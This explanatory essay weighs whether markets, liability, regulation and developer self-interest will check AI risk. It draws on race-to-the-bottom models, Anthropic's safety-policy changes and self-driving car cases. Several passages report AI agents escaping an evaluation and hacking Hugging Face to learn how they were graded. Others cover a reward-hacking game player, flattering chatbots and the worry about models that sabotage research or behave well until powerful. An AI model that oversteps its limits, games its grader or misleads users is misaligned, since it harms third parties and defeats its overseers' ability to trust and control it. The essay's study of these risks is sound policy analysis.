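# Markets, regulation and treaties as checks on AI risk, and whether managing near-term harms also reduces existential risk

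## What does it mean to say that society will correct AI risk on its own?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harms ranging from a bad medical prediction to, as some researchers fear, the end of humanity. People in AI policy have long disagreed about how much of this danger society will deal with on its own, as it did with dangerous cars, mines and medicines, and how much requires a deliberate effort to prevent the worst outcomes. Those who trust society to correct the risk on its own point to customer demand, legal liability, regulation, treaties and developers' self-interest. These are corrective forces, meaning pressures that make developers reduce danger without anyone specifically trying to prevent the worst outcomes.

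Existential risk is the risk of those worst outcomes, which are human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make its overthrow impossible would count as such a loss even if it killed nobody. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse, whether or not humanity could recover from it.

Near-term harm is harm that AI already causes or soon could. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, describe a typical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether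 a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing the tool was using physicians' own judgment that a patient had the condition.

Misuse is the use of AI for harmful ends. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes a report by the AI company Anthropic on criminals and foreign state-sponsored groups that used the company's models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and it can happen without anyone meaning to do harm. In a boat-racing game that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, an AI player learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of heading for the finish line.

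Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A partial example occurred in July 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got onto the internet while OpenAI was evaluating them, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The episode ended, so it was a temporary loss of control rather than the permanent one that worries people most. It also involved an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those whose decision led to it, because OpenAI chose to run the evaluation and Hugging Face suffered the break-in.

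### Two separate claims

People who say that society will correct AI risk on its own mean that ordinary pressures will constrain dangerous AI before it causes a catastrophe. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, sketches the simplest version of this view, in which market competition will reward safe and responsible development, and government intervention would be unnecessary or even counterproductive. Fuller versions also rely on courts, regulators and treaties.

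Spillover is the reduction in existential risk that comes as a side effect of work on near-term harms. The spillover claim is that this reduction is large enough that little work needs to target existential risk directly. Narayanan and Kapoor give one argument for it. Better cybersecurity and tougher infrastructure, which society needs anyway against human attackers, would also protect it from a misaligned AI system. In Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss one another's work, a reviewer of their essay concludes that preparations made today against superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would turn out to be badly aimed when the time came. The reviewer adds that nothing in the essay counts against laws on misinformation, deepfakes, job losses or environmental damage.

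Either claim could be true without the other. If developers feared losing control of their systems enough to prevent it, society would correct the risk even if a law against deepfakes had contributed nothing. Conversely, security work against everyday hackers might protect a power grid from a rogue AI system even if no customer, court or regulator had made AI developers more careful.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

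Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the fullest statement of the claim that society will correct AI risk on its own. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they do not use "normal" to mean harmless. In their September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that AI companions and "AI psychosis", an effect of chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers.

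Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods take time to spread from the laboratory to the rest of the economy. Developers have to turn a method into a product, the product has to find users, and the users have to adapt their habits, jobs and organisations to it. Each step can go only so fast. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had tried generative AI, but its use accounted for only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty kinds of software that predict how individuals will behave, such as criminal-risk and insurance scores, and found that most used simple statistical methods that are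 decades old. They give safety as a major reason.

They argue that benefits and risks arrive when somebody deploys a system, not when a laboratory develops it. They therefore conclude that slow adoption gives society time to notice trouble and many places to intervene, even if capabilities advance rapidly.

They expect business to provide most of the restraint in the meantime. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write, and so a growing share of human work will consist of instructing and supervising AI systems. Organisations will also try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal if it took the order literally. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important work.

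Regulation addresses risks that the market doesn't correct. Buyers can seldom judge how safe a product is. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which firms competed by skimping on safety at other people's expense, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. They argue that this race to the bottom stops once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. Regulation can also respond to failures in automated systems. High-speed trading software probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices, and new curbs on trading followed.

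The events of 2026 most directly challenge the premise that AI systems pose risks only once they are deployed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real-world systems in testing before deployment. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against attacks during testing. The argument can still hold if "deployment" includes any test that gives an AI system tools and a possible route to the internet. But then some of the most important deployments happen inside a few companies, at a pace those companies set and where their customers can't see them.

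Narayanan and Kapoor conceded from the outset that markets and regulators might fail to control AI risk. Competition might be so lucrative that companies or states deploy AI without adequate control, though they expected such arms races to stay within particular sectors, where regulators could deal with them. A company might grow so big that its eventual bankruptcy would be "little consolation", because the company could take civilisation down with it. They imagined an agent that controls almost every consumer device and wipes out data on a catastrophic scale. An agent might also escape from an inconspicuous firm and copy itself. Adoption might outpace regulation, though Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no such rush in consequential uses. They left military AI out of their analysis, and they admitted that market forces and regulators had done poorly with social media, where it is hard to trace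 a harm to a product.

Those exceptions are large, because arms races, runaway agents and military systems make up much of what people have in mind when they worry about an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from those people on how seriously to take such scenarios. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero, and that research might settle the question.

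Kapoor and Narayanan ask more of institutions in their later writing. By May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, they were stressing that attackers can use AI without waiting for slower organisations to adopt it. They expected schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and did not think the transition would be "smooth by default". In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called for serious reform of institutions and far more investment in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This position is closer to a belief that ordinary institutions can cope if people put a great deal of work into them than to a belief that AI risk will take care of itself. The claim that society will correct AI risk is more plausible in that form.

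### Five conditions for a correction that works

To prevent a catastrophe, a corrective force has to meet five conditions, though several forces may help one another to meet them.

For society to correct AI risk on its own, the danger must become apparent early. This condition, visibility, requires people to recognize the clues, not just that clues exist. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had turned a software storage tool into an improvised message board. According to Axios, OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

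Those able to reduce the danger must also have a motive to do so, meaning that they lose by leaving it alone. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, doubts that AI companies have this motive. In *What Went Wrong*, NYU Tandon's short commentary on the OpenAI incident, Cappos says that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally, which Cappos calls "the fundamental dilemma".

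Fit means that the problems they fix are the ones that would cause the catastrophe. A company can fix the fault its customers complain about and leave a more serious one in place. Training has made chatbots less biased and offensive, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, but the training that teaches them to refuse dangerous requests has proved extremely brittle.

Coverage means the pressure reaches every developer that could cause the catastrophe, since one careless developer may be enough to cause it. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make coverage much harder. Kapoor and Narayanan say these models are only months behind the most capable closed models.

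Finally, the response must come in time. Whether it does depends on how fast AI improves and spreads, and on how fast legislatures and companies move. A five-year delay might be harmless with one technology and fatal with another.

Car safety in the United States eventually met all five, but it took decades. Crashes were visible from the start because they happened in public and in large numbers, but the motive to prevent them was missing. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturers' responsibility. People blamed bad drivers and bad roads, and a seat belt added to the cost of a car without obviously helping to sell it. By the mid-1960s, around 50,000 Americans a year were dying in traffic. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed the design of the cars, and the next year Congress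 gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles.

The 1966 law gave manufacturers a motive, since they could no longer lawfully sell a new car that fell short of the standards. It also had coverage, because the standards bound every company selling new cars in the country, including foreign ones. Fit was never much in doubt, because seat belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns protect people in ordinary crashes, which are the crashes that kill people in cars. No rarer, larger kind of car crash threatens millions at once. The weak point was speed, since the law came nearly six decades after Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. In one sense the response still came in time, because the country survived every crash and could keep learning from later ones.

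In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) draws a lesson from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay: new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. He admires the essay but doubts that the comparison will hold if AI systems start to build better AI systems, because cars changed the world without turning themselves into different and more dangerous things.

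### When the first failure cannot be undone

People can learn from an accident only if some of them survive with the power to change something. After a fatal crash, the victim's family can sue, engineers can study the wreck, and the manufacturer can improve the next model. After human extinction, nobody would be left to do any of this, and under a permanent dictatorship, nobody would have the power to. A catastrophe that killed millions but left governments and courts working would fall in between, because people could still respond, though only after those deaths.

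When a failure is irreversible, every condition except fit is harder to meet, and a failure of fit cannot be repaired. People have to see the danger in tests, in theory or in smaller accidents, because they cannot wait to learn from the disaster itself. The motive to act cannot come from damages or fines that a court would impose afterwards. Coverage has to be close to complete, whereas road-safety regulation can work despite a few bad manufacturers. The response also has to come in time, because one that arrives even a year late cannot undo the harm.

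A run of years without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a technology carries a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster from which society cannot recover. Over fifty years the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40 per cent. In the other 60 per cent of cases, people might well conclude that they had never been in danger. If society could recover from the disaster, people could learn from the first one and reduce the risk in the remaining years.

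Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting such numbers on AI because they are based on neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model. They also reply more directly that the first failure need not be irreversible. If AI systems earn trust gradually, each will show its faults while it still has little power, and people will correct them then. A pessimist can agree that this would be enough but doubt that recoverable failures of the right kind will reliably come first.

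## Do developers have enough reason of their own to be careful?

A company that builds dangerous AI may lose customers, face lawsuits from injured people, and incur fines from regulators. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask whether these ordinary pressures are strong enough to make AI developers careful.

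In an ideal market, a company and its customers both know how risky a product is. Customers pay less for a risky product, so the company earns back what it spends on safety. Liability law and regulation are meant to correct the market where it falls short. Askell and colleagues think these pressures together are the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

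They expect each pressure to be weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and its developers often can't predict how it will fail, so an overconfident company may unintentionally spend too little on safety. Many harms are externalities. For example, a biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial hurts defendants rather than the courts that buy it. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Regulators need technical knowledge that is hard to get, and companies can move to another country. If one system leapt years ahead of the rest, its owner might gain a huge advantage before customers or courts could react.

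Competition makes this worse. If being first is valuable and one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals' prospects fall, so they have a reason to cut their testing too. If they all do, each ends up in roughly the same position in the race but with a more dangerous system. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting.

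The argument depends on an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues admit may not exist, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this.

### Two models of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

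Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and both µ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, it falls to zero.

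Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their capabilities. For the original two teams, the chance rises from a half to two thirds if each learns its own capability, because a weaker team takes more risk to compensate. The chance is also two thirds if each team knows both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a different model, in which companies copy whatever strategy has been working for others. Skipping safety makes a company *s* times as fast, but it loses the prize if a disaster follows. In a range of risks that Bova and colleagues call the "dilemma zone", the companies would do better if all were safe but drift into being unsafe. For a large prize and no effective regulator, the model's payoffs put the zone between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), although the paper prints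 the inequality signs the other way round. If skipping safety doubles a company's speed, the zone runs from a 50 per cent to an 83 per cent risk of disaster. At higher risks, companies choose safety to protect their own prize, while at lower risks even the companies as a group gain from hurrying.

Those percentages are not forecasts. In this model, "society" means only the companies combined, so harm to anyone else is left out. If that harm is included, safety is worthwhile at much lower levels of risk, including many at which all the companies would willingly rush.

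### Would developers race towards their own deaths?

An obvious objection to applying such models to extinction is that AI developers can't escape an existential catastrophe the way a factory owner can escape smoke by living upwind. Developers would therefore have the most reason to avoid the risks that matter most. Askell and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They write that a company won't treat widespread harm as somebody else's problem if it also hits the company or its customers, though the company may still give that harm too little weight.

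Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team, and the teams in their model still skimp on safety. But when *e* equals 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster, which is strange if the disaster is human extinction. A defender of the objection would set *e* much lower. With five teams and µ equal to 1, the model predicts total safety when *e* is 0.2 or less. The disagreement is then about how much worse extinction is than losing, and whether that difference gives developers enough reason to be careful.

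A small game between two firms helps answer both questions. Each firm chooses to be careful or to hurry, without knowing what the other will do. The winner gets 100 and, for simplicity, keeps it even if a catastrophe follows. The chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent if a careful firm wins and 10 per cent if a hurried one does. If only one firm hurries, it wins 90 per cent of the time. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. In a catastrophe, each firm loses a fixed amount, whoever caused it.

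| | Each firm values its own loss at 200 | Each firm values its own loss at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 48 each | 40 each |
| One hurries | 71.8 for the hurried firm, −8.2 for the careful one | −1 for the hurried firm, −81 for the careful one |
| Both hurry | 30 each | −50 each |

When the loss is 200, each firm does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Its expected payoff is 71.8 instead of 48 against a careful rival, and 30 instead of −8.2 against a hurried one. So both hurry, which leaves both worse off than if both had been careful and makes catastrophe ten times as likely. Each firm hurries even though it regards its own destruction as twice as bad as victory is good. Against a careful rival, hurrying raises the risk of catastrophe by 8.1 percentage points, which lowers the firm's expected payoff by 16.2, but it also raises the firm's chance of winning by 40 points,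 which adds 40.

When the loss is 1,000, a firm that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too, since its expected payoff is 40 with care and −1 if it hurries. Mutual care is now stable. But if the firm expects its rival to hurry, it should still hurry, for an expected payoff of −50 rather than −81. Care would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 10 to 9.1 per cent, because the hurried rival would probably win, and most of the danger comes from that outcome. A firm should therefore be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 43 per cent chance that its rival will be. For care to be the better choice whatever the rival did, the loss would have to exceed about 4,400, or 44 times the prize.

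The objection is therefore partly right. Developers who fear a catastrophe enough are not tempted to exploit a careful rival, but they still need to trust one another. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation easier. The prospect of a shared catastrophe provides only one of them, heavy shared losses if everyone cheats. The other four are trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little exposure if a rival cheats, and little advantage from cheating.

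Mutual care also requires developers to agree about the danger. Suppose one firm in the 1,000 game believes a hurried winner would cause a catastrophe 5 per cent of the time instead of 10. It then expects 44 from hurrying against a careful rival and 40 from being careful, so it hurries. The firm doesn't want a catastrophe and, given its beliefs, isn't being reckless. One sincerely optimistic firm is enough to end mutual care, and informed people's estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two.

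Fear of catastrophe can even be a reason to race. In the LessWrong discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter, RogerDearnaley, gave some illustrative numbers. If a company thinks that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60 per cent when a competitor does, it would keep going even if it cared about survival above all else, because stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. But every company in the race can believe that it is the responsible one, and they can't all be right.

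The two-firm game leaves out many factors that could make cooperation easier or harder. Real developers choose repeatedly, watch one another and can respond to what they see, all of which favours cooperation. There are also more than two of them, which works against it. They can choose intermediate levels of care, and governments can change the payoffs. The game also leaves out everyone else's losses, and even a firm that correctly weighs its own destruction may not weigh the deaths of eight billion other people.

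### What developers have promised and done

Anthropic's record is the best test of voluntary restraint, because the company has promised a lot in public. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

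Some of this worked. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the safeguards its policy required for models that might help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It has kept these safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous content.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "a collective action problem" as the reason, the same problem Askell and colleagues had identified seven years earlier. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".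 Anthropic also turned some future security measures, such as protection against model theft by state-level attackers, from commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They had never thought a pause likely, and would rather the company be honest about its constraints than make a commitment it wouldn't follow. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. That loss of trust matters in itself if, as in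 the 1,000 game, how careful each firm is depends on what it expects the others to do.

The February policy reads almost like a set of instructions for that game. For its most capable models, Anthropic promised to delay as needed if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. It also promised to delay until its safety measures matched its competitors', if it had strong evidence that all of them had the catastrophic risk under control. These promises do not cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that people worry about most. (Anthropic last updated the policy in May 2026.)

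Yet Anthropic did slow down in a close race. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company wanted time to improve its security against model theft and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, whereas one had prompted OpenAI's pause that autumn. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other safety projects. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company would extend the delay if necessary. It also adopted, as an experiment,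 a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Research continues while pretraining is on hold, so a six-week gap in one company's schedule doesn't hold the technology back by six weeks. The group estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

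These estimates measure only how much time the world gains. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could also make this particular model safer, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it will. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and was moving its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that such a public sham would invite a whistleblower.

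There are also signs that restraint can spread. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, and by November the company had begun working with them. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive promised to match the commitment. Such evaluators could supply some of the trust that the two-firm game lacks, since each company would have better grounds for believing the other was being careful. Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that American companies could coordinate, because laws against price-fixing can also get in the way of an agreement to slow down.

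Amodei calls the wider strategy a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but thinks the trade-off is bad, because leading on safety this way means Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned. Karpf noted in September that Amodei was worried about all this, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

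So far, developers have adopted safeguards they could afford and accepted delays that still let them compete. None has yet shown that it would permanently give up the lead.

### Is a safer model simply a better product?

Developers may not have to sacrifice anything to be careful. Askell and colleagues expect customers to value safer and more secure systems more highly, other things being equal. A coding agent that deletes files or an assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, suggested that teams may have to make their AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in the real world at all. In that case, a company would fund a good deal of alignment research even if nobody there had thought about extinction.

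This is a serious argument against the assumption that care only slows a firm down. In the two-firm game with a loss of 200, both firms hurried. But if careful work improved the product so much that a firm that hurried while its rival took care won less than about 58 per cent of the time, instead of 90, each firm would choose care whatever the other did, without needing to trust its rival or fear for its life.

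But customers reward the results they can see, such as a pleasing answer or a program that runs, and they can't easily tell whether the system gave them what they wanted or only appeared to. Chatbots that flatter their users show how much a pleasing answer can differ from what the user wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a more worrying case, because a system that succeeds in hacking its grader gets the same high score as one that does the work. Training and selling systems based on such scores would reward the hacking too.

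Developers see more of their models than customers do, because they test them at length and use them to build the next ones. A model that secretly sabotaged their research would hurt them directly, so they have a commercial reason to look for hidden faults, though not necessarily the ability to find them. Anthropic has had trouble even with the simpler task of determining what its models can do. Its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't prove that the risk is high. Longer studies take so much time that more powerful models are released before the studies are finished.

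The product argument works best for faults that bother the buyer soon after the sale. It is much weaker for a system that behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise, since customers will have no reason to reject it before then. It hardly applies to misuse, because someone who wants help with a pathogen will see a refusal as a defect, and the people it protects aren't paying for the product. Microsoft made a similar point about facial recognition, which buyers can use to invade privacy or suppress political speech. Safeguards against such uses cost the seller money and mainly benefit people other than the buyer, so Microsoft asked for regulation that would require every company to invest in them.

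## Do customers and investors reward safer AI?

Passengers in self-driving cars have a strong reason to care about AI safety, so if the market rewards careful AI companies anywhere, it should do so there. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it has, and they think safety helped determine how four American projects fared. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had a worse one. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and critics often accused Tesla of using its customers to test unfinished software. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025, Waymo led the field, Cruise was about to shut down, Uber had sold its unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and official scrutiny.

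### Who punished the careless firms?

Customers played only a small part in Cruise's fall. In October 2023 one of its cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. Michigan Public (2023) reports that Cruise kept expanding for the next few weeks and launched driverless rides in Houston. At one point it had been giving 10,000 rides a week, according to The Robot Report. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The department also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the accident. If Cruise did withhold it, riders had little chance to react to the worst of what had happened.

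GM withdrew its money more slowly. Cruise had lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and the suspension delayed any return on that spending. GM first planned to cut its 2024 budget for Cruise by "hundreds of millions of dollars". In December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxis, though its executives had insisted for more than a year that the cars would return (Mathews, 2024). GM cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market" (KQED). It did not mention safety, but Cruise had fallen behind partly because the DMV had taken its cars off the road.

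The Uber and Tesla cases offer even less evidence about customers. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Uber was still testing the cars with human backup drivers, so it had hardly any self-driving customers to lose. Tesla did have customers, and they stayed. A driver died while using Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser at the federal road-safety agency. By May 2022 the agency had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no apparent reason. Tesla still launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025.

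Waymo has kept its lead and now runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. It claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). But on 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had just driven into a closed section of Route 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall after more than a dozen similar incursions. After the ban, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Federal investigators were meanwhile examining whether an earlier recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running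 school bus stop signs*).

Road workers and schoolchildren, who aren't paying for the ride, bear much of the danger from those faults. A passenger might not notice that the car had ignored a school bus. But Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California's order had no force. That suggests the company was protecting its reputation or guarding against lawsuits, as well as obeying its regulator.

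Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role in the self-driving car industry "small but helpful", with the threat of losing a permit always in the background. The record up to 2026 suggests its role was larger than that. Four companies are too few to isolate the effect of safety, especially since Waymo, the most careful, also had an early start and Alphabet's money. Still, Waymo did benefit from its careful work once a regulator was willing to remove a dangerous competitor.

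Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media is the exception. Critics blame many social ills on the algorithms that choose what people see, but TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on such algorithms more heavily. After a car crash, people can usually tell which car was involved, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas even researchers disagree about what social media has done to its users. Society has also had a century to decide what it expects of carmakers.

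These cases suggest that, as a rough rule, buyers punish harm that they can see, trace to a product and suffer themselves. Social media users may suffer harm without being able to trace it, and the pedestrian whom Cruise's car dragged was not a customer who could stop using the service. The most visible harm may also not be the largest. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* pointed out in 2023 that everyone notices when a rogue robotaxi disrupts their morning, but most people won't notice a decline in drunk driving. Public anger could therefore hold back a technology that saves lives, while people overlook one that gradually causes deaths.

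### What chatbot users do

The clearest case of users switching chatbots on principle came at the end of February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its contract. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later, after the department agreed to similar limits. Many ChatGPT users were furious despite those limits.

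Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the market-research company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app almost four times as often as the day before. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and 51 per cent on the Saturday, and overtook ChatGPT's for the first time on 2 March. Claude also reached the top of Apple's American app chart, up from 124th a month earlier.

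ChatGPT lost far fewer users than the uninstall figure suggests. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, but some of that may have been an ordinary weekend dip, since they were down only 2 per cent from the previous week. Worldwide, its daily users rose by 3 per cent on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, so they can't show whether the people who left stayed away. Anthropic's November securities filing showed that its revenue grew enormously over the following months, but the company also released new models in that time, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the dispute.

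The protest may nevertheless have influenced OpenAI, though users weren't the only people criticizing its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The rule about buyers therefore has exceptions, since these users acted over harm that would mostly fall on others. But this was about as easy a case as consumers will ever get, because one announcement tied the issue to one company and they could download a rival product for free.

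Customers can also want a less safe product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI later said that users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, though some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. That August it replaced the underlying model, GPT-4o, with one that it said flattered people less. So many users protested that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

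### What people say and what they buy

In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view. More than a billion people around the world use AI, but people can use it and sincerely want it to develop more slowly. A student who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and doesn't noticeably slow AI development. That student could sensibly keep using it and vote for a law that would slow everyone down. Because consumers can't buy slower AI development, sales figures don't measure how many people want it.

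People also treat safety for themselves differently from safety for others. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked Americans to imagine a self-driving car that had to either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger. In one survey, 76 per cent thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. But when asked what they would buy, participants leaned towards a car that protected its passengers at all costs. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to make the sacrifice. These choices were hypothetical, and real buyers might care less about either kind of safety once they saw the price.

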